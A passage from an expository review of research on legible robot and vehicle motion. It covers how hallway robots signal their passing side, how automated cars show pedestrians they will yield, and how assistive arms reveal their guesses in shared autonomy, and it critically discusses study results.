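To make a passing side legible, a planner needs a number that represents it. One way to get this number is to track the direction of a straight line from the robot to the person. The line points ahead of the robot at first and behind it after they pass, so it makes half a turn. Seen from above, it turns anticlockwise if each keeps to their own right and clockwise if each keeps left. *Winding Through* (Mavrogiannis, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) presents a planner based on this rotation. The direction of the turn gives the passing side, and the amount of turning so far shows how much of the pass is complete, whatever the exact paths.

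Social Momentum, an earlier method, uses the pair's angular momentum, which measures how strongly the line is turning at a given moment. Leaving out a constant factor, it is:

L = x·v_y − y·v_x

Here x and y are the person's position relative to the robot, with x measured to the robot's right and y straight ahead. The person's velocity relative to the robot is v_x and v_y in the same directions. L is zero if the two are on course to collide. Its sign shows which side they will pass on, and its size grows as they steer farther clear of each other.

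In a made-up example, a robot rolls along a hallway at 0.33 metres per second. A person 3 metres ahead walks towards it at 1.1 metres per second, 20 centimetres to the left of the robot's path. The robot can go straight on or use part of its speed to move sideways.

| Robot's sideways movement | L | Clearance if both keep going |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | 20 cm |
| 10 cm per second to its right | 0.58 | 41 cm |
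| 10 cm per second to its left | −0.02 | 1 cm |

While the two are still 3 metres apart, a slight drift to the right doubles L, but the same drift to the left puts them on course to collide. Social Momentum estimates which side people are likely to take from their recent movement, then picks the action that makes L larger in that direction. If the person changes sides, the sign of L changes and the robot adjusts to match. This is a form of exaggeration that shows which side the robot will take, rather than which bottle it will reach for.

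Mavrogiannis, Thomason and Knepper (2018) introduced the Social Momentum method because people can't infer from a robot's destination how it will avoid them. In simulations, the method led to less tangled paths than common collision-avoidance methods. Their user study suggested that observers can more easily infer what is happening when paths are less tangled, though this finding is about patterns of movement, not about walking beside a robot.

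A later study put 105 people in a cramped laboratory with a moving robot. According to Mavrogiannis's summary in *Harmonious Mobility for Robots that Work with and around People*, people accelerated less and reported fewer disruptions when the robot used the passing-aware method than when it used other methods. One participant wrote, "I barely noticed the robot when I was performing the tasks". This comment doesn't show whether people understood the robot's intentions early or simply never found it in their way.

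Social Momentum also needs space because it moves the robot as far to one side as possible. Mavrogiannis and colleagues note that this can be undesirable in a dense crowd. The planner in *Winding Through* instead rewards the robot for making progress past people on either side. Other groups have also designed robot motion to convey the passing side. *On Legible and Predictable Robot Navigation in Multi-Agent Environments* (Bastarache, Nielsen and Smith, 2023) extends the definitions of legibility and predictability to passing sides by letting the goal regions move.

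### Five controllers in the same hallway

Goyal and colleagues compared the two intent representations directly. They built a hallway 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long from room dividers and asked 45 people, mostly students in their early twenties, to play factory inspectors. Each person walked from one end to the other six times per trial, putting a coloured sticker on an easel at each end. A wheeled robot, Stretch 2, was supposedly there to record the colours. It always travelled in the opposite direction, so each walk included a head-on encounter. People set off when a gong sounded.

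Everyone completed five trials, one with each of five controllers, in varying order. Every controller planned 3 seconds ahead, assumed that the person would keep their current speed and direction, and revised its plan 20 times a second. They differed in what they tried to convey:

- The functional controller only made progress and avoided collisions.
- The destination controller also favoured motion that made one end of the hallway look more likely to be its goal than the other.
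- The fixed-side controller had two imaginary goals, to the left and right of the hallway's end. The researchers assigned one at random, and the robot made that one legible.
- The adaptive-side controller used the same two imaginary goals but chose the side that the person seemed less likely to take, and kept updating the choice.
- Social Momentum increased the pair's angular momentum, as described above.

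The destination controller and both controllers with imaginary goals gave more weight to the early part of the motion, as the original legibility score does.

At every moment of each encounter, the researchers calculated how close the robot and the person would come if neither changed speed or direction. The conflict-resolution time is how long before the closest approach this predicted clearance rose above 0.8 metres and stayed there. They also calculated the robot's share of the avoidance, which is how much of the reduction in conflict came from changes in the robot's motion rather than the person's. People rated the robot's competence and the discomfort it caused on scales from 1 to 9.

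| Controller | Conflict-resolution time | Robot's share of avoidance | Competence | Discomfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Momentum | 1.63 s | 23% | 5.75 | 2.52 |
| Adaptive side | 1.16 s | 19% | 5.66 | 2.30 |
| Fixed side | 1.22 s | 18% | 5.05 | 2.95 |
| Functional | 0.28 s | 14% | 5.05 | 2.53 |
| Destination | 0.08 s | 9% | 4.62 | 3.09 |

People walked at about 1.1 metres per second and the robot moved at up to 0.33, so they approached each other at roughly 1.4 metres per second. At that speed, the person and robot were about 2.3 metres apart when a typical encounter resolved under Social Momentum, compared with about 40 centimetres under the functional controller. Under the destination controller, they were almost level.

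Social Momentum had a significantly longer conflict-resolution time than the other two side controllers, adaptive-side and fixed-side, which had longer times than the functional and destination controllers. People also walked more smoothly with all three side controllers, as measured by average acceleration. They rated Social Momentum and the adaptive-side controller as more competent than the other three, but rated the fixed-side controller no higher than the functional one.

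The robot did less than a quarter of the avoiding with every controller. This may be partly because a robot moving at 0.33 metres per second cannot do much to get out of the way of someone walking three times as fast.

### Why revealing the destination did not help

In a corridor, a robot's straight path reveals its destination. Each metre it travels takes it a metre closer to one end and a metre farther from the other. With path length as the cost, the formula from the reaching experiments gives the end ahead a probability of 88 per cent after 1 metre and 98 per cent after 2. A functional robot also takes the straight path, so the destination controller could add almost no information. Goyal and colleagues also say that legible and predictable motion coincide here.

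People in this study hardly needed even that much evidence, because they had watched the robot travel the length of the hallway all session and heard the gong when it was ready to go again.

The destination controller may also have made matters slightly worse. Its robot did significantly less of the avoiding than the functional controller's, probably because the extra reward for heading to the far end made stepping aside relatively less rewarding. Participants complained that it "ignored my location" and "took the same path I was moving". They rated it more mentally and physically demanding than Social Momentum and the adaptive-side controller.

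The comparison shows that a destination is the wrong thing to convey when everybody already knows it. It is less informative about hallways with side doors, where a robot that drifts left might be making room or about to turn into an office. A person walking towards it would then want to know both which side it will pass on and where it is going.

### Did people read the robot's intent?

Goyal and colleagues interpret a longer conflict-resolution time as a sign that people worked out earlier which side the robot would pass on. This is plausible, but the measure depends on where the person and the robot are both going. If a person walks straight along one wall and the robot moves over to the other, the predicted clearance rises early even if the person never looks at the robot.

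The measure also favours Social Momentum. Angular momentum, as defined above, equals the predicted clearance multiplied by the pair's relative speed. In the example, 0.41 metres times 1.42 metres per second is 0.58. Social Momentum therefore rewards almost the same quantity that the researchers used to judge it, so some of its lead over the other side controllers was to be expected. The longer times for the fixed-side and adaptive-side controllers are more informative, because those controllers steered towards imaginary goals and were not directly rewarded for this quantity. The robot's share of the avoidance is also calculated from the predicted clearance, so the two measures are not independent evidence.

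After each trial, participants rated the statement "I was quickly and accurately able to tell where the robot wants to go", and their ratings did not differ significantly between the five controllers. The researchers turned to the two behavioural measures only after this result, in what they describe as a post hoc exploratory analysis. The ranking stayed the same when they moved the threshold from 0.8 metres to anything between 0.6 and 1.0.

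The wording of the statement may explain the lack of a difference. "Where the robot wants to go" most naturally refers to its destination, which was obvious in every trial. People could therefore have given all five controllers the same answer even if they recognised the passing side sooner with some of them. If so, the study has no direct evidence that they did.

One of the three researchers, Mavrogiannis, also created Social Momentum, and the team tuned each controller separately. A comparison by another group would therefore be useful, particularly for the small differences between Social Momentum and the adaptive-side controller, and less so for the large gap between the side controllers and the functional one. The team has published its code.

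A more direct test would ask people which side the robot will take. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Bharath and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar online study, in which 210 people watched short videos of a four-legged robot and predicted what it would do next. The videos compared expressive motion with lights, text and sound, and some showed the robot passing someone. However, the viewers did not have to get out of the robot's way. A hallway study could combine the two approaches by blocking the person's view partway through some encounters and asking which side the robot is about to take.

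### Signalling a side and being considerate

The two best-rated controllers signalled a side and also adjusted to the side the person seemed to prefer, which any pedestrian would appreciate whether or not the motion was legible. The fixed-side controller helps separate these two effects, because its robot signalled a side just as clearly but had picked it at random.

The fixed-side controller resolved conflicts almost a second earlier than the functional controller and let people walk more smoothly, but people rated both 5.05 for competence. The adaptive controller had nearly the same conflict-resolution time and share of avoidance as the fixed-side one, but people found it more competent and less uncomfortable, and both differences were significant. Committing to a side early seems to have made the encounters go better, and choosing a side that suited the person made people think better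 of the robot. One participant said the fixed-side robot "didn't adapt to my walking style".

Local custom does not explain the smoother encounters either. Across all controllers, the person and robot passed on the customary side in 69 per cent of encounters. This rose to 81 per cent with the destination controller and 76 per cent with the functional one, because those robots signalled no side and left the choice to the person. If following the custom made encounters smooth, these two controllers should have done best. The study's clearest evidence that the robot's motion changed what people did comes from the fixed-side controller. Only about half of its encounters followed the custom, as one would expect if people adjusted to whichever side the robot had taken.

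But a robot that heads for one side also leaves the middle of the hallway free. A cart parked against a wall is easier to pass than one in the middle, even though it signals no intention. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that a complaint such as "almost always in my way", made about the functional robot, may reflect obstruction as much as unclear intent. Choosing the side at random therefore separates the effect of signalling from that of choosing a convenient side, but not from that of making room.

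Two further controllers could help with that. One would move the robot over just as far as the fixed-side robot, but only at the last safe moment, giving people the same space without the early warning. The other would keep the robot near the middle for longer and show its side with a light. Space and signals may have different effects. Agrawal, Akthar and colleagues (2026), in *Point of View*, found that passing distance affected how disturbing people found a robot, while a signal such as a nod made its behaviour seem more sociable.

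Repetition may also have helped the fixed-side controller. People met the robot six times per trial, so if it kept to the same side throughout, they could have remembered that side after the first encounter instead of inferring it from the robot's motion.

### Passing while distracted

People in real corridors are often looking at their phones. Goyal and colleagues represent this with a parameter, λ, in the observer model:

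P(side | motion) = exp(−C(side) ÷ λ) ÷ [sum of exp(−C ÷ λ) over both sides]

C(side) is the cost of the observed motion if the robot intends to pass on that side. A larger λ represents a less attentive person, whose beliefs stay closer to an even split. As λ approaches infinity, the person learns nothing from the motion.

The researchers predicted that legible motion would help distracted people more than attentive ones, because an attentive person can share the work of avoiding a collision, while a distracted person needs the robot to make it easy. The formula on its own suggests the reverse. Suppose an ordinary path's cost is 0.5 higher if the robot intends the wrong side, and a legible path's cost is 2 higher. For an attentive person (λ = 1), the legible path raises the probability of the correct side from 62 to 88 per cent. For a distracted person (λ = 4), it raises the probability only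 from 53 to 62 per cent.

The second study used the same hallway with 45 new participants and three of the controllers. While walking, people listened to a spoken passage through earbuds and answered comprehension questions on a phone. Compared with the attentive participants from the first study, they reported about twice the mental demand and walked at 0.96 metres per second instead of 1.11.

| Controller | Conflict-resolution time, attentive | Conflict-resolution time, distracted | Robot's share, attentive | Robot's share, distracted |
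|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Momentum | 1.63 s | 2.35 s | 23% | 24% |
| Adaptive side | 1.16 s | 1.78 s | 19% | 23% |
| Functional | 0.28 s | 0.81 s | 14% | 20% |

Conflicts again resolved earliest with Social Momentum and latest with the functional controller. Distracted people also walked significantly more smoothly with Social Momentum than with the functional controller, while the adaptive-side controller's smaller improvement was not significant. But the predicted extra benefit did not appear. The researchers found no evidence that distraction changed how the controllers compared on any of the measures they tested for this effect.

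The conflict-resolution times may not show how early people inferred the robot's side. If they did, distracted people would have inferred it half a second sooner than attentive people, even with the functional robot. Slower walking lengthens the times by only about a tenth. A better explanation may be that the robot did more of the avoiding when people were distracted. The functional robot's share of the avoidance rose from 14 to 20 per cent, and the researchers report that robots accelerated more sharply around distracted people. People busy with a phone may also have chosen a side early and stayed on it. The two studies used different people, which could explain some of the change.

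Attentive people rated Social Momentum and the adaptive-side controller as more competent than the functional one, but distracted people's ratings did not differ significantly between the controllers. Goyal and colleagues suggest that people may need to pay attention to legible motion to appreciate it. This is plausible, but their own test found no evidence that the pattern of ratings differed between the two studies. A difference can easily be significant in one group and not in another by chance, and the distracted participants also gave more uniform ratings overall.

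The distraction was fairly mild. The recording played at a slow 90 words per minute, and 91 per cent of participants answered every question correctly. The robot also moved slowly, which probably let people concentrate on the questions without much fear of a collision.

Among distracted people, the advantage of Social Momentum over the functional controller was larger for those who walked faster. It reduced average acceleration by 0.12 metres per second squared at the slower end of the range of walking speeds and by 0.25 at the faster end. This result is exploratory, and the overall test for an effect of walking speed was not significant, but the pattern fits the idea that an early signal matters more when there is less time. A head-on approach along the full 5.8 metres takes about 4 seconds when the robot moves at 0.33 metres per second, and would take about 2.6 if it moved as fast as the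 person.

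## Cars that show pedestrians they will yield

Someone waiting to cross a road wants to know whether an approaching car will stop. In the observer model, the car's two possible goals are "will yield" and "will not yield". If the car holds its speed until the last safe moment to brake, its motion until then is consistent with both goals, just as a straight reach could be for either of two bottles.

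Drivers seldom nod or wave to show pedestrians that they will yield. *Automated vehicles that communicate implicitly* (Sripada, Bazilinskyy and de Winter, 2021) cites a field study at a crosswalk in which no driver gestured and 96 per cent of pedestrians did not either. Pedestrians rely mostly on the car's speed and distance. They may also infer social intentions from its motion, according to *Hacking Nonverbal Communication Between Pedestrians and Vehicles in Virtual Reality* (Schmidt, Terwilliger and colleagues, 2019).

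An automated car can show a pedestrian that it will yield by braking earlier or harder than necessary, stopping well short of them, or shifting sideways in its lane. All of these depart from the most efficient way to drive and would be odd if the car were about to drive past.

### Braking harder than necessary

Amann, Probst and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Behavior Planning for Implicit Communication using a Probabilistic Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction Model*, describe a planner that chooses how to brake by estimating how the pedestrian will react. It uses the time gap, τ, which is the car's distance from the crossing point, d, divided by its speed, v. If the car's acceleration is a, which is negative during braking, the time gap changes at this rate:

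τ̇ = −a·d ÷ v² − 1

At constant speed, the time gap shrinks by one second every second, a rate of −1. Under "target braking", the steady deceleration that stops the car exactly at the pedestrian, the rate is −½. Amann and colleagues call this the minimal safe behaviour. It avoids a collision, but the gap keeps shrinking until the car stops, so a pedestrian who thought the gap too short at the start has little reason to change their mind. If the car brakes hard enough, the rate becomes positive and the gap grows.

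The model then estimates the probability that a pedestrian will accept this behaviour as a reason to cross:

P(accept) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−1.7 × (τ̇ − 0.5)))

In a made-up example, a car is 30 metres away and travelling at 36 km/h, or 10 metres per second.

| Deceleration | Where the car would stop | Rate of change of the time gap | Probability of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | It drives past | −1 | 7% |
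| 1.67 m/s² | At the pedestrian | −0.5 | 15% |
| 3.33 m/s² | 15 m short | 0 | 30% |
| 5 m/s² | 20 m short | 0.5 | 50% |

The full model combines this probability with another that depends on the size of the gap, and assumes that the pedestrian checks the car repeatedly. If the acceptance probability stayed constant and alone decided each check, the chance that a person had crossed after four checks would be 48 per cent with target braking and 76 per cent with twice that deceleration. A brief touch of the brakes has less effect because the pedestrian may miss it.

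The same calculation gives a 25 per cent chance that someone steps in front of a car that hasn't slowed at all, which seems far too high. Accounting for the size of the gap reduces this problem, but the predicted chance of crossing can still only rise with each check. Amann and colleagues approximated the model's numbers from earlier studies and tested the planner only in simulation.

People are also worse at seeing deceleration than the formula assumes. Sripada and colleagues review evidence that people judge acceleration by comparing a car's speed at different moments rather than perceiving it directly. In one experiment, most participants could tell whether a nearby car was slowing from 15 km/h, but not whether a more distant one was slowing from 40 km/h. If a car brakes very early, the pedestrian may not notice.

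### Early and late braking on a test track

Lau, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *From Visions to Reality*, tested early and late braking with a real car and 43 pedestrians on a closed track in Germany. A hidden driver operated the car, which participants believed was automated. It approached at 30 km/h and stopped 7.5 metres from them. When braking early, it began 27.5 metres away and slowed at 1.73 m/s². When braking late, it began 20 metres away and slowed at 2.77 m/s². The researchers asked participants to cross as soon as they recognised that the car would yield. In two other runs, the car drove past.

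Contrary to the researchers' prediction, people started crossing sooner after late braking, but most of the difference comes from timing each crossing from the start of braking. Without any light signal on the car, people set off 1.94 seconds after late braking began and 3.06 seconds after early braking began. A car travelling at 30 km/h takes 0.9 seconds to get from the early braking point to the late one. If both times are counted from the early braking point, when the car was 27.5 metres away, they are 2.84 seconds for late braking and 3.06 seconds for early braking.

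In both conditions, participants set off, on average, when the car had slowed to about 11 km/h and was 9 or 10 metres away. They may have relied more on the car's low speed than on the start of braking. If so, early braking helps mainly by making the car slow sooner, which the gentle early braking in this study hardly did.

An earlier real-car study by Dey and colleagues, described by Lau and colleagues, found that when the car had a light that signalled yielding, people were more willing to cross if it braked early, or gently over a longer distance, than if it braked late and hard. The study used the same strong deceleration of 5.17 m/s² from either 45 or 24 metres away.

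A car that brakes early can also slow down too much. *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a review, reports that people started crossing quickly when cars braked early and lightly, but that a yielding car could be harder to understand if it approached slowly. A pedestrian who sees a car creeping along 20 metres away may wonder whether it is yielding or looking for a parking space.

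### Shifting within the lane

In a hallway, a robot that moves sideways shows which side it will pass on. Sripada and colleagues tested whether a car could shift sideways to show that it would stop. It wasn't obvious which direction should mean yielding, because a car that moves towards a pedestrian might seem to be either pulling over for them or threatening them.

The observer model supports the first reading, because a car that is going to drive past has a reason to leave more room, while moving closer makes sense mainly for a car that will stop. Human drivers seem to signal in the same way. In an earlier study that Sripada and colleagues cite, researchers asked drivers to show through their driving that they would not stop, and most moved about half a metre away from the pedestrian.

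In the experiment, people watched 10-second videos of a car approaching at about 40 km/h and held down a key whenever they felt safe to cross. The researchers analysed responses from 1,104 people in 66 countries. For half of them, the car moved towards the viewer when yielding and away when driving on, and for the other half it did the opposite. The shift was 0.4, 0.8 or 1.2 metres, and began either 50 metres away, before the car braked, or 30 metres away, as it braked.

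Moving towards the pedestrian worked better as a sign of yielding. With larger shifts, people held the key more while the car was still slowing down and found its behaviour more intuitive. The direction made little difference to how safe people felt when the car was not going to stop.

However, fairly few people understood the signal. After watching 56 videos, participants were asked why the car had sometimes steered left or right. Only about 34 per cent correctly explained that it was signalling whether it would yield, even though half of all participants had learned beforehand that the direction meant something. Another 10 per cent blamed a technical fault or the driver. In a pilot study that did not ask after each video how intuitive the car's behaviour was, only 7 per cent understood the signal.

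People's preferences also depended on what they had seen. Over 80 per cent of those who had watched the car move towards them when yielding preferred that arrangement, but those who had watched the opposite were evenly split. Sripada and colleagues conclude that people would need training. A planner also cannot ensure that the shift always signals yielding, because a car may move towards the kerb to get round something in the road and then drive on.

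The turn indicator made yielding cars seem more intuitive too, although it was on just as often when the car drove past. Sripada and colleagues suggest that people associate the indicator with a car pulling over to park. A familiar signal can make people more confident even when it doesn't help them predict whether the car will stop.

### Lowering the nose without braking

When a car brakes, its weight shifts forwards and its nose dips. Pedestrians recognise this dip as a result of braking. With active pitch, a separate mechanism lowers the nose to make braking more visible.

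Sripada and colleagues describe an experiment by Dietrich and colleagues that combined three braking patterns with four kinds of pitch. The car's nose stayed level, dipped in proportion to the braking, dipped more than that, or dipped before the braking began. People started crossing earlier when the car braked hard and early. They generally disliked every kind of pitch except the proportional one, and said they expected the dip to match the braking.

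*Evaluation of communication between automated vehicles and pedestrians*, a 2023 dissertation from the University of Freiburg, reports that people in virtual reality decided to cross sooner when the car used active pitch, an external display or both. The combination seemed to work best. In a later experiment with a real car, a display and a sound helped people, but none of three pitch motions had any effect. The benefit of pitch in virtual reality may therefore not extend to the street, where the movement could be harder to see.

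If active pitch did work, whether it misled pedestrians would depend on what the car did next. If the car yields and the extra dip only makes its braking easier to notice, the pedestrian correctly expects it to stop. The dip exaggerates the evidence for a true conclusion, as the robot arm's swing to the right did. A dip before the car brakes is more questionable, because the pedestrian briefly sees a sign of braking that has not begun.

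A car that will stop can still mislead pedestrians if its nose dips too far for how hard it is braking. Suppose the car in the earlier example, 30 metres away and moving at 10 metres per second, decelerates at 1.67 m/s² but dips as if it were braking twice as hard. A pedestrian who trusts the dip expects the car to stop 15 metres away. After two seconds, they would expect it to be 16.7 metres away and moving at 3.3 metres per second, but it is 13.3 metres away and moving at 6.7, twice the expected speed. The pedestrian correctly expected the car to yield but overestimated how much room they had, and they may have used that estimate to decide when to step out.

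The worst case is a car that lowers its nose and then fails to stop. Normally, braking causes the dip, so if the brakes fail, the nose stays up and the pedestrian gets no false reassurance. An actively lowered nose can dip just as far when the brakes fail or the software changes its decision, wrongly signaling to the pedestrian that the car will stop.

Braking signals that a car will yield and also reduces the danger, whereas only lowering the car's nose leaves it at full speed. A car that has slowed from 36 to 18 km/h has lost three quarters of its kinetic energy, so a pedestrian who wrongly relied on it has more time to escape and would suffer a weaker impact. Like lowering the nose, braking doesn't guarantee that the car will stop, since it can speed up again.

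Some evidence on cars that fail to do what they signalled comes from encounters between automated cars and human drivers. In *Communication via motion* (2021), a sideways shift by the automated car helped to show an oncoming driver who had the right of way. Trust fell significantly after drivers experienced a failure of the automation. The study concludes that designers must prevent a failure from changing the car's manoeuvre, because the human driver cannot control the resulting situation. A pedestrian in the middle of the road would probably find it even harder to recover.

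### Lights and text

A car can also signal with lights, text or projections on its exterior, which researchers call external human-machine interfaces (eHMIs). Whether automated cars should have them is still contested (Eisele, 2025, *Effects of Novel eHMIs on Pedestrian-Vehicle Interactions*).

The main argument against external interfaces on cars is that pedestrians can decide whether to cross without them. *External Human–Machine Interfaces for Automated Vehicles in Shared Spaces*, a review, describes research in which pedestrians could make this decision from the vehicle's motion alone. In *Not all explicit cues help communicate* (2024), participants rated speed, distance and yielding as more important to their decisions than any external feature of the car. Their crossing decisions depended mostly on whether the car yielded and hardly differed between five exterior designs.

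On the German test track, Lau and colleagues fitted their car with a band of light that was off, steadily lit to show that the car was automated, or pulsing to show that it would yield. The pulsing always began when the car was 27.5 metres away. When the car braked early, the pulsing and the braking started together, and people set off after 1.96 seconds, compared with 3.06 seconds without a light.

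With late braking, the light began pulsing 0.9 seconds before the car slowed down. People started crossing 1.98 seconds after the pulsing began, almost the same delay as with early braking. They seem to have timed their crossing by the light, regardless of what the car was doing. Seven of the 43 started crossing before the car began to brake.

This was sensible in the experiment, because the researchers had explained the light in advance and the car stopped on every run in which it was lit, in both training and the test. But a pedestrian on a real street who had learned the same habit would have no protection if the light came on by mistake. People were also less comfortable when the light and the braking did not match. With the pulsing light, they rated their trust in the car at 5.84 out of 7 after early braking and 5.23 after late braking. Without a light, the timing of the braking made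 no significant difference.

A display can also change how people interpret its absence. People felt less safe with the steady light than with no light at all, perhaps because they had learned about the pulsing and were waiting for it. If most automated cars had a yielding light, pedestrians might similarly assume that a yielding car with a broken light would not stop.

Lights are ambiguous when a car's motion does not support them. In *A Study on the Effects of the Dynamic Features of Light-Based eHMI* (2026), people who saw lights on a car that was not slowing were almost evenly divided over whether they could cross. The study also considers a car that slows for some other reason and will not yield. Its slowing wrongly suggests that it is safe to cross. Lights can correct this impression, since a rapidly moving pattern made more people decide not to cross.

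Text can be more precise, but short messages can still be ambiguous. In *Importance of Instruction for Pedestrian-Automated Driving Vehicle Interaction* (2021), a car displayed a message only after it had stopped, saying in Japanese that it was not moving. The researchers avoided telling people to go first because they did not want the car to command pedestrians and create a question of liability. They acknowledge that someone might think the message means the car has broken down. *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* (2020), a review, reports that people could not tell whether an undirected light was meant for them or for someone else.

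Motion is especially poor at conveying more complicated messages. *Uncertainty on Display* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of showing 26 people in virtual reality how confident a car was that they wanted to cross. In some trials, a screen on the front showed "90%" or "20%" while the car braked steadily. In others, the car slowed down, sped up and then stopped, with larger speed changes for low confidence. The percentages were clearer and people preferred them, while the motion was ambiguous, particularly at low confidence.

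The comparison put motion at some disadvantage, because even the "confident" car sped up partway through. But it shows the drawback of using motion to communicate. Pedestrians judge their safety from a car's speed and distance, and a car that speeds up to express hesitation makes both harder to judge.

The best argument for leaving the car's motion alone and using a separate signal is that people can check a light against the car's speed if the car drives normally. An artificial dip or an expressive change of speed alters the evidence they would use for that check. The argument is weaker against braking a little early or stopping a few metres short, because these actually give the pedestrian more time and space.

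The test-track results also suggest that the light should come on only once the car has started braking. When the light and the brakes started together, people still set off about a second sooner, and nobody following the light could have stepped out in front of a car that had not yet begun to slow.

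## Robots that show what they believe or cannot do

When a person steers a robot arm with a joystick, the robot has to guess their goal. In shared autonomy, the system combines the person's commands with the robot's assistance, which can help people with motor impairments pick things up or feed themselves. The person needs to know what the robot has guessed so that they can let go of the joystick if the guess is right and correct it if it is wrong. The robot's motion therefore has to convey a belief that may be weak or mistaken.

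### Revealing a guess at the joystick

*Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that assists in a way that reveals its guess about which object the person wants. It gives each object a probability and updates the probabilities from the person's joystick input, assuming that people mostly push towards what they want and avoid unnecessary effort. With ordinary assistance, the robot heads straight for the most probable object, so if a tissue and a cup lie in nearly the same direction, the person can't tell which one it has picked.

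The robot cannot plan a whole legible path in advance, because the person may push the arm elsewhere at any moment. Liu and colleagues therefore score one small movement at a time, 30 times a second. For a movement a and the robot's current guess G*, the score is:

L(a) = log P(a | G*) − log P(a | G′)

P(a | G) is the probability that a person who wanted G would push that way, and G′ is whichever other object best explains the movement. The robot chooses the movement that maximises λ × L(a) minus the distance left to G*, where λ is the weight on legibility. With two objects, L(a) rises with the difference between the movement's progress towards G* and its progress towards the other object. The observer model makes the same comparison for a reach between two bottles.

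The system also divides control between the person and the robot. The person's share is normally 60 per cent, but falls to as little as 20 per cent when the robot is confident and close to the goal it has guessed. If the person lets go, the robot takes over completely.

In a simulation, 20 people steered a dot towards one of two targets that were only about 2 degrees apart as seen from the starting point. Each trial paused halfway so that people could say whether the robot had understood them and which target it had inferred. People rated the robot's behaviour in separate trials.

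| Measure | No legibility (λ = 0) | Medium (λ = 5) | High (λ = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said the robot had understood them | 38% | 96% | 99% |
| Named the robot's inferred target correctly | 54% | 96% | 99% |
| Intuitiveness, out of 10 | 3.90 | 6.70 | 8.35 |
| Quality of collaboration, out of 10 | 4.25 | 7.00 | 6.95 |

People also pushed the joystick less when the motion was legible. Medium and high legibility did not differ significantly in effort or in the answers to the two questions, and some people found the high setting too assertive. Dragan and Srinivasa found a similar plateau when they tested seven caps on exaggeration.

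Fifteen people then used a real arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 cm apart. With legible assistance, average ratings rose from 5.08 to 8.25 for intuitiveness and from 5.28 to 8.17 for collaboration. Average joystick input fell by 27 per cent, but trials took 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9, and the test statistic implies that every participant was slower on average. If the input figure is an average over time, as in the simulation, total input fell by only about 18 per cent because the trials were longer. The researchers did not pause the real arm to ask questions, partly for safety, so the direct evidence that people recognised the robot's guess comes from the simulation.

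Liu and colleagues describe their work as the first to bring legibility into shared autonomy. However, in *Communicating Robot Conventions through Shared Autonomy* (2022), Jonnavittula and Losey had already used assistance to teach people to exaggerate their joystick movements, so that the robot could recognise their task from fewer inputs. Liu's robot instead makes its guess about a person's goal clearer to that person.

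### When the guess is wrong or weak

The simulation hardly tested wrong guesses. In at least 92 of the 100 trials with medium legibility, people said that the robot had understood them and correctly named its target, so the robot had presumably guessed the target they wanted. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test confident mistakes, and warn that legible motion could make a wrong guess more noticeable but harder to ignore. A person might see the error sooner, but have only 20 per cent of the control until their pushing lowers the robot's confidence.

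A robot can also look more confident in its guess than it is. The formula for choosing a movement does not include the robot's confidence, so the robot exaggerates towards its best guess as strongly at 51 per cent confidence as at 99 per cent. Confidence affects only the robot's share of control, which is 40 per cent even when the robot is almost undecided. If the person lets go to see what the robot will do, they see the exaggerated movement at full strength. One remedy would be to increase λ with confidence, so that an undecided robot does not exaggerate.

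Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy*, used a robot that moves in the average direction of the possible goals, weighted by their probabilities. If two goals are at 50 per cent each, it aims between them. Because people can easily miss this cue, the researchers also displayed the probabilities as percentages. In studies with 25 people online and 10 in person, people gave less input when they could see the percentages. The researchers conclude that people give up control more readily when the robot is right about the goal and intervene more when it is wrong, but the tests they report compare overall input without separating right guesses from wrong ones.

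Showing people the robot's guess also changes what the robot can infer when they push it. Suppose the display gives the fork 80 per cent and the spoon 20 per cent, and the person pushes in a direction that brings the arm equally close to both. An ordinary robot learns nothing from this, but a person who wanted the fork could have let go, so the push is evidence for the spoon. Hoegerman and colleagues' model accounts for this by penalizing effort more when the person's goal already has a high displayed probability. In this example, a push of one unit with a rationality setting of 1 raises the probability of the spoon from 20 to 31 per cent. In a further study with 12 people, this rule significantly reduced input in all three kitchen tasks.

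Liu's robot reveals its guess through its motion, but its model of the person doesn't account for this. It may therefore underestimate how strongly someone objects when they keep pushing.

### Supervising a robot that makes mistakes

A robot can also learn from a supervisor who steps in when it is about to make a mistake. Learning programs often treat a correction as evidence of what the robot should have done, and the lack of one as approval. Legible motion ought to help, because a supervisor who sees early that the robot's arm is heading for the wrong place can correct it sooner.

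*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 60 people. Each supervised a robot arm as it placed 64 coloured shapes into matching holes, and could take hold of the arm at any time. The robot planned to succeed in either 25 or 75 per cent of trials, and its motion was legible, predictable or deliberately misleading. Participants believed that the robot was learning from them and that their pay depended on its success, but it followed fixed plans and everyone received the maximum payment. The researchers explained the deception afterwards.

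The researchers found no evidence that legible motion led people to correct the robot earlier or helped them judge whether it would fail. With the more competent robot, people stepped in after an average of 13.6 seconds when the motion was legible and 13.5 seconds when it was predictable. With the less competent robot, the averages were 14.8 seconds for legible motion and 14.3 seconds for predictable motion.

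This is weak evidence against legible motion, since each combination of competence and motion had only ten participants. An early cue also could do little to help in this task. People usually waited until the less competent robot had covered about 95 per cent of its path, when any motion would have revealed its target. In half of the planned failures, the robot was heading for a spot near the right hole instead of for another hole, and swinging away from the other holes cannot reveal such a small miss.

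The robot's competence had a clearer effect. When motion was legible or predictable, people corrected the more competent robot earlier, with about 15 per cent of the path remaining. Wang and colleagues had expected people to correct a robot later if they trusted it, and suggest that people instead hold a capable robot to a higher standard. Their analysis overstates the certainty of the timing results because it treats about 1,950 corrections from 60 people as independent.

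The error rates they report do not fit together:

| Measure | Less competent robot | More competent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Planned failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Planned successes that people corrected | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Uncorrected trials that were planned failures | 4.1% | 7.1% |

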